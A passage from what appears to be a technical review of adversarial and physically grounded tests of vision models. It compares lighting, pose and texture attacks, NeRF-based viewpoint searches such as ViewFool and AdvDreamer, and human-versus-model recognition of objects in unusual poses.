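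Lighting attacks held up much better than shape attacks when the camera moved. Lighting that Liu optimised for one view of an object also fooled the classifier on 29.4% of other views, rising to 64.2% when it was optimised for five views. For shape attacks, the figures were 0.6% and 3.6%. Shape attacks seem to work rather like pixel attacks, through a fine pattern that matters from one camera position, whereas bad lighting affects the whole object. Both kinds of attack also fooled other networks, at rates from about 40% on DenseNet to 81% on AlexNet. Those rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same networks fail under random changes of light or shape.

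Liu compared gradient attacks with random changes on the original classifier, letting each lighting weight change by at most 0.1. Out of 10,000 attempts, the gradient attacks succeeded more often. However, a gradient attack uses several renders, and each random attempt appears to have used only one.

One test used real photographs. Liu trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, with and without 100 added rendered images. The classifiers then labelled 500 photographs of oranges, taken in a laboratory under projected light patterns. Accuracy was 4.6% with no rendered images, 40.4% with randomly lit ones and 65.8% with adversarially lit ones. Much of the gain came from adding renders at all, but the further 25 points from adversarial lighting suggest that the search found lighting that also matters in real photographs. The result is preliminary, as Liu acknowledges,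 because the test used only one kind of object.

### Attacks with the same limit on visible change

The low success rates of scene attacks in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues on 14 scene parameters came from an ordinary renderer. They also attacked 233 rendered images through a differentiable one, a neural network that had learned to imitate rendering. They let the search change three things:

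- surface normals, the direction in which the surface faces at each pixel
- illumination, a map of how much light arrives from each direction
- material, a set of numbers for how the surface reflects light

Each attack ran for up to 120 steps and changed each pixel's colour by at most 18 levels out of 255. The researchers ran the same attacks on the program that answers questions about simple objects, using 100 images on which it had answered every question correctly.

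| What the attack changed | Success on AlexNet | Success on ResNet-34 | Success on question answering | Typical visible change (ResNet-34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 9.3 |
| Illumination | 29.6% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 55.2 |
| All three scene properties | 94.4% | 94.9% | 90.7% | 16.4 |

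The last column gives the root-mean-square change in a pixel's colour, in thousandths of full brightness.

Most of the 94.9% success rate probably comes from changes to the surface normals, which are physical only in a weak sense because the altered normals needn't fit together into any surface that could exist. The figure is therefore weak evidence that physical attacks are nearly as strong as pixel attacks. The images were 448 pixels square, so with two angles per pixel the attack could set about 400,000 numbers, each affecting only a tiny part of the image. Zeng and colleagues attribute the high success rate to this local effect. Changes to illumination and material alter many pixels together, and they failed in most cases even though they changed the image more.

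The attacks were limited to barely visible changes in lighting, so the 14% and 30% success rates are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform under larger changes, such as a sunset.

The errors in question answering were sometimes strange. In one case, the program answered "no" when asked about the shape of an object. A system can usually rule out that kind of answer from the wording of the question alone, so the attack had disturbed more than the program's recognition of the object.

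With the ordinary renderer, Zeng and colleagues succeeded on 22 of 100 question-answering images within 500 steps, while a pixel attack with the same number of steps succeeded on 66. The differentiable renderer gave better results, but the gradients may not be the reason, because the experiments with the two renderers changed different parameters.

### Five gradient steps against five samples

Jain and colleagues compared gradients and sampling more directly. They used Redner, a ray tracer with edge sampling, so their gradients account for the movement of outlines. They retrained the last layer of two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, to sort renders into 12 categories such as bus, bench and helmet, then attacked the 3,670 test images.

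The researchers adapted three well-known pixel attacks and ran each for five steps. Iterative FGSM moves every parameter by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. Gradient ascent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, within a limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. All three could alter the camera angle and the object's vertices. As a gradient-free comparison, the researchers tried five rotations per image and counted the network as failing if it misclassified any of them. They drew the rotations either at random or from a Halton sequence, a list of points that spreads evenly over a range.

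| Search | VGG-16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.5% | 69.7% |
| Five random rotations, up to 43° | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Five Halton rotations, up to 43° | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| Five Halton rotations, up to 17° | 75.7% | 79.3% |

The five evenly spread rotations beat every gradient attack on both networks, although they changed fewer parameters. Jain and colleagues still call sampling inefficient, because it takes five tries to get one useful image. That argument isn't convincing, since each gradient attack also took five steps, and every step required computing a gradient as well as rendering an image.

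A wider range doesn't seem to explain the result either. Against VGG-16, five FGSM steps of 0.15 could change each pose number by up to 0.75, which is the same 43° if the numbers are in radians. Against ResNet-50, the steps were three times as large. The gradient attacks might still do better with more steps or better tuning. They also have an advantage when the aim is a small change, since the samples limited to 17° did worse than all three gradient attacks.

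The failures themselves look genuine. Thirty people judged 15 of the altered images each and named the object correctly 98% of the time.

Changing one scene property at a time can miss failures that appear when several change together. In a separate experiment on street scenes, Jain and colleagues attacked SqueezeDet, an object detector, with software that splits an image into editable parts. The detector scored 99.4 on mean average precision, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Altering any one of colour, weather, foliage, position, rotation or shape left the score at 98 or above. Altering position and rotation together lowered it to 82, and adding shape lowered it to 65.9.

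In the classification experiment, changing the lighting had no effect on accuracy. This conflicts with Liu's results and with the 42% error rate that Madan and colleagues found by searching over lamps. The results may differ because the experiments let the light vary to different degrees, or because 12 dissimilar categories are easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000. Lighting can cause failures, but how often it does depends on the set-up.

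### When gradients are worth having

Gradients are most useful when there are many parameters and the image changes smoothly with each of them, as it does with lighting weights, surface colours and the vertices of a fine mesh. For Liu's 147 lighting weights, estimating the gradient by nudging each weight up and down would take 294 renders per step, while a short formula gives the exact gradient.

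A pose has only six numbers, so a gradient saves little searching. The image also changes abruptly as parts of the object come into view, and a gradient search can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, as it did with Engstrom's rotated photographs. This fits Jain's results, the low hit rate in Alcorn's study and the poor performance of gradient descent on camera positions in Madan and colleagues' study. Black-box search also works when the tester can't see the model's weights. It is the better default for poses and viewpoints unless the tester has a good starting point and only wants to refine it.

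Researchers have mostly applied gradients to texture, where they work best. Texture attacks predominate in the survey by Hull and colleagues, who attribute the interest in texture to the field's origins in attacks on flat images, and the neglect of lighting to a lack of tools for controlling it realistically across a scene. The survey lists few pose attacks, and even that list overstates how often gradients have found bad poses, because it includes the work by Zeng and colleagues, who moved objects with an ordinary renderer.

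### Adding gradients to a photorealistic simulator

Differentiable renderers typically lack rain, traffic and moving people. Simulators built on game engines such as Unreal Engine have all of these but provide no gradients. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, combined the two in a tool called UNDREAM. It repeats these steps:

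1. Unreal Engine draws the scene, and the detector under attack processes the images.
2. The tool calculates how the loss depends on each pixel.
3. Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer with a matching copy of the object and camera, turns this into a gradient for the object's texture.
4. The tool updates the texture and puts it back on the object in Unreal Engine.

The two factors of the chain rule therefore come from different renderers, and the gradient is accurate only to the extent that the renderers match. For example, fog that exists in Unreal but not in the Mitsuba copy would be missing from the second factor. In the reported examples, the method still lowered the classification accuracy of DETR, a widely used detector, from 100% to 9.5%, with no limit on how conspicuous the texture could be.

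UNDREAM lets the user control weather, lighting, camera path and the movement of objects, but the search optimises only the texture. The same is true of its successor, *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), which was tested more widely. ALLUDE offers ten objects, each in its own scene, along with nine weather settings, five camera paths, four attack methods and three detectors. The researchers sampled 100 of the 5,400 possible combinations and, in each one, optimised a texture to hide the object from the detector.

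They excluded 14 of the 100 because the detector missed the object before any attack, which they attribute to the weather and the camera path. This is sensible for a study of deceptive textures, but in a scene search those 14 would be the findings, because the detector missed ordinary objects that nobody had tampered with.

The attack succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86 combinations. It worked in 78% of the combinations with a fixed, raised camera and 20% of those where the camera flew past. Weather made no significant difference, but each texture was tested only in the weather it was optimised for.

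In a second test, a single optimised texture on a car reduced DETR's detection score to zero in all nine weather settings. A random pattern also lowered the score to 0.10 or less in five of them, including night, although the detector found the unpainted car every time. On the three moving camera paths, the random pattern did at least as well as the optimised one. Weather and viewpoint therefore account for much of the results in these tests, and the search optimises neither.

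Finding the worst weather and camera path in ALLUDE wouldn't require gradients. There are only 45 combinations for each object, so a tester could run them all.

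## Searching camera views of reconstructed and generated scenes

Most of the searches described so far rely on hand-made 3D models. Someone has to build or buy each model, and it may not look much like the real object that a camera will encounter. Since 2022, several groups have instead computed scenes from photographs, which lets them search views of a real object. But computed scenes contain errors, and a search for images that fool a classifier may find those errors instead of difficult views.

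### From photographs to a searchable scene

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that stores one object or scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour c and a density τ, which is high on solid surfaces and near zero in empty air. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at a series of points, and adds up the colours:

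C = Σ_i T_i α_i c_i, where α_i = 1 − exp(−τ_i δ_i) and T_i = (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)…(1 − α_{i−1}).

Here δ_i is the distance to the next point, α_i is the scene's opacity at point i, and T_i is the fraction of the ray not blocked by nearer points. Fitting a NeRF means adjusting the network until the images it renders match photographs taken from known camera positions.

The fit can be wrong wherever the photographs provide little evidence. If the fit leaves a faint grey haze with α = 0.1 in front of a yellow bus, a pixel showing the bus through the haze will be 10% grey and 90% yellow. Photographs taken only from above don't show an object's underside, so a view from below is partly invented.

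Gaussian splatting stores a scene as many soft coloured blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back with the same sum, using each blob's opacity at that pixel as α. This is much faster than querying a network along every ray. Blobs that fit together well from the photographed angles can look like spikes or leave gaps from others. Splatting is more common in rebuilt driving scenes, and none of the searches below uses it.

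Image-generating models need the least input. Some can turn a single photograph into a rough 3D object, and others can redraw a photograph with an object moved or the light changed. They fill in whatever the photograph doesn't show based on what they have learned from many other images about how things usually look. If a photograph shows only the front of a bus, the generated back may look plausible without matching the real one. The model may also alter parts that should have stayed the same.

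### Searching for a region of bad views

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for camera positions from which a classifier mislabels an object stored as a NeRF. The camera has six numbers, v, three for rotation and three for position. Their method doesn't look for a single bad v. It looks for a probability distribution p(v) that produces bad views again and again:

maximise E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ H(p).

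The first term is the classifier's average loss over views drawn from p. The second is the entropy of p, H(p) = −E[log p(v)], which is larger when p is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the single worst view, because an average can't exceed the maximum. The weight λ sets how much a wider region counts relative to a higher average loss.

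Dong and colleagues give several reasons for seeking a region of views rather than a single view. Nobody can place a real camera at exactly the computed position, so a failure that disappears when the camera moves slightly is of little practical use. The NeRF's errors also differ from view to view, so they alone are unlikely to fool the classifier across a whole region. The entropy term also keeps the search from settling too early on a poor local maximum, and the resulting views are more likely to fool other classifiers.

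The search takes these steps for each object:

1. Fit a NeRF to 100 images taken from around the upper half of the object.
2. Start with a bell curve over six unbounded numbers, u, with centre μ and width σ. Convert each draw into a permitted camera setting by v = a tanh(u) + b, where a is half the permitted range and b is its midpoint.
3. Draw 50 camera settings, render the object from each, and record the classifier's loss.
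4. Use the losses to move the centre and change the width.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a hundred times.

For example, yaw can range from −180° to 180°, so a = 180 and b = 0. A draw of u = 0.5 then gives a yaw of 83°.

A NeRF is differentiable, so the researchers could in principle have computed gradients through it. For a 400 by 400 image, however, that would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. They estimated the gradient from samples instead. If each draw is u = μ + σε, where ε is standard random noise, the loss term contributes these updates:

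∇μ = average of L σ ε
∇σ = average of L σ (ε² − 1)/2.

Suppose σ = 0.2, and one draw with ε = 1 has a loss of 3 while another with ε = −1 has a loss of 1. The first average is (3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2)/2 = 0.2, so the centre moves towards the draw with the higher loss. The width grows if the draws far from the centre have higher losses, and shrinks if the nearer ones do. The entropy term has its own formula, which needs no rendering. The method needs only loss values from the classifier, so it can treat the classifier as a black box.

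The method is slow, taking about 6.5 hours per object to fit the NeRF on one graphics card and another 4.5 hours to search. The whole project used about 500 GPU days, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

### How often ViewFool succeeds

The main test used 3D models of 100 rigid objects from BlenderKit, an online library. Dong and colleagues fitted a NeRF to renders of each model, so they could later compare the NeRF's images with the original model. The table shows how often the classifiers were wrong with λ = 0.01.

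| What the camera could change | Random views, ResNet-50 | Views drawn from the found region, ResNet-50 | Centre of the region, ResNet-50 | Centre of the region, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 38% | 55% | 67% | 59% |
| Rotation only | 52% | 84% | 96% | 91% |
| Both | 54% | 89% | 98% | 92% |

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassified about 19% of the images used to fit the NeRFs, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, misclassified about 21%.

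The random column averages over 100 views per object, while the centre column comes from an optimised view, so the comparison understates random search. A hundred random draws would probably have included a bad view of nearly every object. ViewFool's advantage is finding a region where most views are bad.

The entropy term widens that region. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of yaw within the region from 4.6° to 21.6°, while the share of failing views fell only from 92% to 89%. Raising λ to 1 hardly widened the region any further but lowered the share to 77%.

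ResNet-50 can fail without extreme angles. When the researchers fixed the camera's position and cut each rotation range to a quarter, so that yaw could vary by only 45° either way, the model still failed at the centre of the region for 79% of objects. When they fixed the side of the object that faced the camera and searched only over tilting, shifting and zooming the picture, it failed for 85%, compared with 98% in the full search. Many failures therefore don't require an unfamiliar side of the object, although ResNet-50 may have misclassified some objects from the fixed side before any search.

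### ImageNet-V

Because each search took a lot of computation, Dong and colleagues turned the results into a fixed test set, ImageNet-V. It contains 10,000 images, 100 for each object, drawn from the regions where ResNet-50 had failed. All the images have a white background.

Most of the 40 classifiers tested in 2022 were right on 70% to 80% of images from ordinary viewpoints, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The best, with 49.85%, was ViT-H, a very large transformer. It was pretrained with MAE, a method in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. Networks trained to resist pixel attacks and networks trained on heavily altered photographs both did poorly.

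Transformers did better than convolutional networks overall. The advantage seems real, at least for these networks, and not just a result of choosing views that fool a convolutional network. Dong and colleagues also ran the search against ViT-B/16 and tested the resulting views on two other transformers. DeiT-B failed on 69.5% of these views and Swin-B on 59.0%, almost the same as their failure rates on views found against ResNet-50 (69.4% and 59.6%). In contrast, the transformers tested by Madan and colleagues did worse than convolutional networks on plain rendered objects.

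ImageNet-V can't give the worst case for any network except ResNet-50, because a search against another network would probably find views that are worse for that network. ViT-H's score of 49.85% is therefore probably higher than it would get on views found by a search against ViT-H.

### Several bad regions at once

A single bell curve can describe only one region, but an object may look unfamiliar both from directly above and from behind. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, plotted ResNet-50's loss against yaw and pitch and found several separate peaks. Their attack, GMVFool, replaces the single curve with a weighted mixture of K curves:

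p(u) = Σ_k ω_k N(u; μ_k, σ_k²).

The weights ω_k add up to 1. To draw a view, the method picks curve k with probability ω_k, then samples from it. The update rules are like ViewFool's, except that each draw updates only the curve it came from, so each curve can settle on a different peak.

Ruan and colleagues compared the methods on four classifiers. The table shows the failure rate over the views each method produced, with the entropy for ResNet-50 in the last column.

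| Search | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DeiT-B | Swin-B | Entropy (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random views | 64.1% | 79.2% | 32.3% | 19.9% | not given |
| ViewFool | 91.5% | 95.6% | 80.4% | 73.9% | −10.14 |
| GMVFool, one curve | 92.1% | 95.8% | 80.6% | 74.0% | −10.17 |
| GMVFool, five curves | 91.6% | 95.6% | 78.9% | 70.2% | −0.69 |

With five curves, the results are almost unchanged on the two convolutional networks and one to four points worse on the transformers, while the entropy rises by about 9.5. More regions can't account for all of that rise, because five separate regions the size of the original would add only ln 5, or about 1.6. Either the individual regions also became much wider, or the entropies aren't calculated in a comparable way.

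In the Swin-B column, only a fifth of random views fooled the network, but ViewFool found regions where almost three-quarters of views did.

GMVFool also uses Instant-NGP, a much faster form of NeRF. The extended version of the paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), reports that it is 160 times faster than ViewFool. If that applies to the search alone, a search that took 4.5 hours would take less than two minutes. The researchers needed the speed because they wanted to use the views to train classifiers as well as to attack them.

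With the faster method they built ImageNet-V+, which has nearly 100,000 images of 1,000 synthetic objects, ten from each of 100 ImageNet categories. In 2023 they tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on it. Among those with standard training, the same MAE-pretrained ViT-H was the most accurate, at only 29.37%. This score isn't directly comparable with its earlier, higher one, because both the objects and the search method had changed.

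### Starting from a single photograph

ViewFool and GMVFool need many pictures of each object and mostly show it against a blank background. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single ordinary photograph and keeps its background. The attack targets vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, and the image-and-text networks on which many VLMs depend. A later version with the same title appeared at ICCV, a computer vision conference (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

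AdvDreamer chains several existing models together:

1. Grounded-SAM cuts the main object out of the photograph, and an image generator fills the hole in the background.
2. TripoSR builds a 3D version of the object from the cut-out.
3. The method rotates, shifts and rescales this object, using six numbers in all.
4. AnyDoor, another generator, puts the object back into the background and adds suitable shadows.
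5. CMA-ES, the black-box search that Madan and colleagues used, chooses the next set of transformations.

The loss doesn't depend on any particular question or task. It uses a network such as CLIP, which converts images and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the two match. For each candidate label, the method measures how well the altered image matches "a photo of a" followed by the label. It turns the similarities s_i into probabilities and uses

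L = −log [exp(s_y) / Σ_i exp(s_i)],

where y is the true label. An image with a high loss no longer looks, to the encoder, like what it shows. Many VLMs take their visual input from an encoder of this type, so Ruan and colleagues expected the same images to cause trouble in captioning and question answering.

Following this loss alone produced bent shapes and physically impossible scenes. Mangled objects are hard to label, so they can have a high loss. The researchers therefore trained a second network to score how natural an image looks. They trained it on 100,000 altered images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had rated on five-point scales for visual realism and physical plausibility. People checked the ratings and corrected obvious mistakes. In each round, the search takes the ten images with the highest loss and keeps the five that the second network scores as most natural.

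The December 2024 preprint gives these accuracies on ImageNet photographs:

| Model | Original photograph | Random transformation | Drawn from the found region | Centre of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 96.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 18.7% |
| BLIP ViT-B/16 | 83.0% | 56.0% | 51.3% | 17.3% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |

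OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 has about 17 times as many parameters as ViT-B/16, but it was no more robust.

Larger VLMs also answered questions about altered images less accurately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.4% on the original photographs to 50.3% at the centre of the region, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 68.6% to 42.7%. Among open models, LLaVA-1.6 fell from 71.2% to 46.9%, LLaVA-1.5 from 68.6% to 53.8%, and BLIP-2 from 53.4% to 28.0%. The altered images came from an attack on OpenAI's CLIP, without access to GPT-4o. On photographs from a standard captioning collection, the average score of GPT-4o's captions fell from 25.0 to 16.1 out of 30, as judged by GPT-4.

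The question-answering losses are harder to interpret than the classification results. The correct answer to a question such as "what is to the left of the dog?" can change when the dog moves. There is also no result for random transformations on these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to the search.

Ruan and colleagues collected 215 of the hardest images, along with physical reproductions, into the benchmark MM3DTBench. They tested 13 VLMs on it, both with multiple-choice questions and by asking for free descriptions. Most scored below 50%. GPT-4o, CogVLM and InternVL did best, while Claude 3 scored 30.0%. The researchers chose the images for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often these models fail in ordinary use. The results date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.

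### Relighting a photograph

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used a similar approach to search over lighting. They describe the light with N lamps, each with a position (x_i, y_i) on the picture, a brightness I_i and a radius r_i. The light at point z of the picture is

F(z) = Σ_i I_i exp(−‖z − (x_i, y_i)‖² / 2r_i²).

The light from the lamps adds up to a map of soft bright patches. IC-Light, an image generator trained to relight photographs, then redraws the scene to match the map. CMA-ES adjusts the lamps to lower the probability that CLIP assigns to the true label. One penalty discourages images that differ too much from the original, as measured by a network's internal features. Another penalises any pair of lamps closer than a set distance δ, because lamps otherwise tend to merge into a single spotlight.

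Liu's 2018 renderer used spherical harmonics to approximate how light shades the surface of a 3D model. The 2025 method uses no 3D model, so it works on any photograph. However, its lamps have no depth, so the realism of the shading and shadows depends entirely on what IC-Light has learned.

Liu and colleagues report that the relit images significantly lowered the performance of CLIP-type networks and three VLMs (LLaVA-1.6, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP). More recent work, such as *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), uses lighting that an attacker could set up physically.

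### Bad views or bad reconstructions

These models may be failing because of smeared textures and invented surfaces in the rendered images, and might handle a clean photograph from the same camera position. This is a worse problem than ordinary measurement error because the search selects whatever raises the loss, including flaws in the image.

ViewFool has the best control for errors in the NeRF, because Dong and colleagues rendered the original 3D model from each view the search had found, which removes those errors entirely. They also filmed real objects. Ruan and colleagues tested AdvDreamer by placing 12 everyday objects in the poses it had found and recording 3,807 frames of video.

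| Test | Failure rate on computed images | Failure rate on the check | What the check used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViewFool, ResNet-50 (2022) | 98% | 91% | Original 3D model, same view |
| ViewFool, ViT-B/16 (2022) | 92% | 88% | Original 3D model, same view |
| AdvDreamer, OpenCLIP (2024) | 100% | 49% | Video of the real object |
| AdvDreamer, LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice (2024) | 75% | 66% | Video of the real object |
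| AdvDreamer, LLaVA-1.5, yes-or-no questions (2024) | 75% | 55% | Video of the real object |

Reconstruction errors explain only a small share of the classifier failures that ViewFool found. The entropy term may have helped keep that share small. Without it, the failure rate dropped more between the NeRF renderings and the original 3D model, from 96% to 87% for ResNet-50 and from 91% to 77% for ViT-B/16. With 100 objects and a single run, the ResNet-50 difference is too small to rely on.

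The NeRFs were also fairly accurate, though their accuracy varied by object. Dong and colleagues measured their quality in decibels, and the scores correspond to a typical pixel error of about 0.7% of full brightness for the best object, a letter opener, and 6% for the worst, a typewriter keyboard. The blank backgrounds probably make the NeRFs look more accurate than they are.

In the physical test, the researchers photographed eight objects with a phone, fitted a NeRF to each and ran the search. They then filmed each object from around the camera position the search had found and took 100 frames from each video. ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the frames for seven of the objects. It never misclassified the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side. It labelled the NeRF's image of a school bus a "harmonica" with 99.6% confidence, and gave the photographs the same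 wrong label with 39% to 69% confidence. The shared label suggests that the shape seen from that angle caused the error, while the lower confidence suggests that the NeRF had exaggerated it. Frames from one video are nearly identical, so the test is closer to eight trials than 800. It also had no baseline of random camera positions, and more than half of random views were misclassified in the main test.

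GMVFool's results provide some indirect evidence. Ruan and colleagues found that different objects of the same category, such as four sofas, have similar bad regions. Random flaws in separate reconstructions wouldn't produce this similarity, but flaws from a shared gap in the photographs could, since the researchers photographed every object only from the upper hemisphere.

The case for AdvDreamer is weaker. Its ImageNet results compare altered images with untouched photographs and with random transformations, but not with photographs that went through the whole chain of generators with the object left in place. This matters because random transformations lowered OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 35 points on photographs but by only 8 points on images that a generator had originally made. Cutting an object out of a real photograph and redrawing it may by itself lower accuracy considerably,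 although real photographs may also be harder.

Another reason for caution is that accuracy was much lower at the centre of AdvDreamer's region than across the region as a whole. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 was right on 18% of images at the centre but on 54% of those drawn from the region. If the model failed throughout the region, the two figures would be similar, as they were for ViewFool. A failure that depends on one exact setting could easily be a quirk of the generated image. Other models also got the images wrong, but this doesn't rule out a quirk, because they would get a damaged picture wrong too.

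The naturalness score helps with visible distortion but not with errors on the back of the object, since an invented surface may look natural. The video test avoids this problem, and about half of OpenCLIP's failures disappeared in it. The other half are still a substantial result, because OpenCLIP had recognised all 12 objects in their normal positions. But without randomly posed objects for comparison, the test doesn't show whether AdvDreamer found especially bad poses or just unusual ones.

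The penalty on visible change limits how far IC-Light can alter a scene when relighting it, but it doesn't distinguish changes in lighting from changes in texture. A tester could check whether redrawing alone causes errors by using IC-Light to reproduce a photograph's original lighting. If the model being tested labelled the photograph correctly but fails on the redrawn version, the redrawing caused the failure.

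## How people, classifiers and vision-language models cope with unusual poses

The 97% error rate that Alcorn and colleagues reported came partly from distant or cropped objects, and they had no human scores to compare it with. Later studies kept the object large and in full view, tested newer networks, and eventually gave people the same task. In these studies, unusual poses look like a smaller problem, but still a problem for most of the models tested.

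### Rotation alone, on 38 networks

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 classifiers on 3D models of 17 objects, including a jeep, a cannon and a park bench. They rotated each object from upright in 2° steps, about one axis at a time, and rendered it at a fixed distance against two fitting backgrounds and a plain grey one. Poses within 10° of upright counted as usual and all others as unusual. They kept only objects that ResNet-50 recognised at least 90% of the time in usual poses.

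Every network was less accurate on unusual poses than on upright views. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had trained on about 300 million roughly labelled images as well as ImageNet, had the smallest drop.

Comparing the 14.5% directly with the 97% would greatly overstate the progress, because the newer test is much easier. Alcorn and colleagues varied their objects' position and distance and also turned them about three axes at once. ResNet-50, an older network with about the same ImageNet accuracy as the Inception-v3 they used, was right on 93% of the usual poses in the newer test. No network lost more than 45.5 points on the unusual poses, so ResNet-50 must have been right on at least 47% of them. Inception-v3 was right on 3% in the earlier study. More than half of the apparent improvement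 therefore probably comes from the change of test.

Abbas and Deny also made their test harder in stages. Turning the objects about all three axes cost each network another 6 to 16.5 points. When the researchers shrank the objects as well, down to a size that was barely recognisable by eye, EfficientNet-L2 was still the best network but was right on only 75% of the images. For most networks, the combined result was close to a simple product:

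P(right when turned and shrunk) ≈ P(right when turned) × P(right when shrunk).

A network that recognizes 80% of turned objects and 90% of shrunken ones would recognize 72% of objects that are both, the product of the two rates. If the rates also multiply for further changes, such as dim light or partial cover, a network could handle each change fairly well and still fail often when several occur together. Multiplying the rates may even underestimate how often networks fail in adversarial searches. In the street-scene experiment by Jain and colleagues, changing position and rotation together reduced performance far more than the product of the separate effects would predict.

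The amount of training data mattered more than the type of network. Networks trained only on ImageNet's million or so images scored near the bottom, those trained on 14 million did better, and the best were trained on 300 million or more. CLIP was an exception, scoring poorly despite its 400 million training images, but it had no final training on ImageNet's categories. Network size also mattered. An EfficientNet smaller than the top-scoring network but trained the same way did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images.

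*Objaverse* (2022) introduced a large public collection of 3D models and used it to repeat Alcorn's design on many more objects, with similar results. It compared accuracy on random rotations with a more lenient score, used as a proxy for how well a network recognizes an object from its usual side. Accuracy on random rotations was far lower, so the networks often failed on objects they could recognize from the usual side.

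### Photographs of real objects

All of these images are renders. Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on about 10,000 frames from videos of real objects in ten categories, such as toilets, bicycles and bananas, and compared the results with those for ordinary photographs of the same categories. The networks scored only 5.2 points lower on the frames on average, and four of those with very large training sets did almost as well as on the photographs. But the people who made the videos had walked around each object where it stood, so the frames show a bicycle's front and back but never its underside.

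Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a large test set of real objects in odd positions, by paying nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app gave each worker a random combination of one of four rooms, one of 50 object rotations and one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45°). After checking, the researchers kept 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those 113, six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet photographs. In what the researchers call a preliminary test, seven people who listed the objects in the photographs were right about 95% of the time.

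It is hard to tell how much of this drop is due to pose. Barbu and colleagues report a gap of 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and 15 points each for viewpoint and background. But they ranked the settings separately for each object category before averaging, which produces a gap even if the setting makes no difference. With about 41 photographs for each category in each room, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 13 points between the best and worst of four rooms. For three viewpoints, the gap from chance would be about 9 points. The reported background gap is therefore barely larger than chance would produce, and chance could account for more than half of the viewpoint gap.

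Clutter explains another part of the loss. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and showed the networks only the contents of the box, which recovered about 10 to 15 points. He estimates that at least 15 points of the loss would remain even in the best case, and agrees that the photographs are much harder than ImageNet's. He also found some wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise. ObjectNet confirms that networks do much worse on real objects in unplanned positions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rotation as cleanly as a renderer can.

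### People and machines on the same images

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared people and AI directly in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They took 3D models of 51 objects, each from a different ImageNet category, rendered every one in 180 random rotations without a background, and ran Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 on the renders. For each object they kept an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet got right and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet got six objects right in every rotation, so those had no third view, which left 147 images.

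Each image came with two possible answers, the correct label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly, so guessing would score 50%. For example, the choices for a rotated stretcher were "stretcher" and "matchstick".

The human observers were 24 Finnish students. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed, to interrupt further processing, and the students then chose an answer with no time limit. In a second round they could look at the images for as long as they liked, and took two seconds on average. Nobody saw the same object in two poses, because recognising an object once makes it easier to recognise again.

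Five pure-vision networks and seven models trained on images and text received the same images and answers. EfficientNet was not among them.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five pure-vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
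| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

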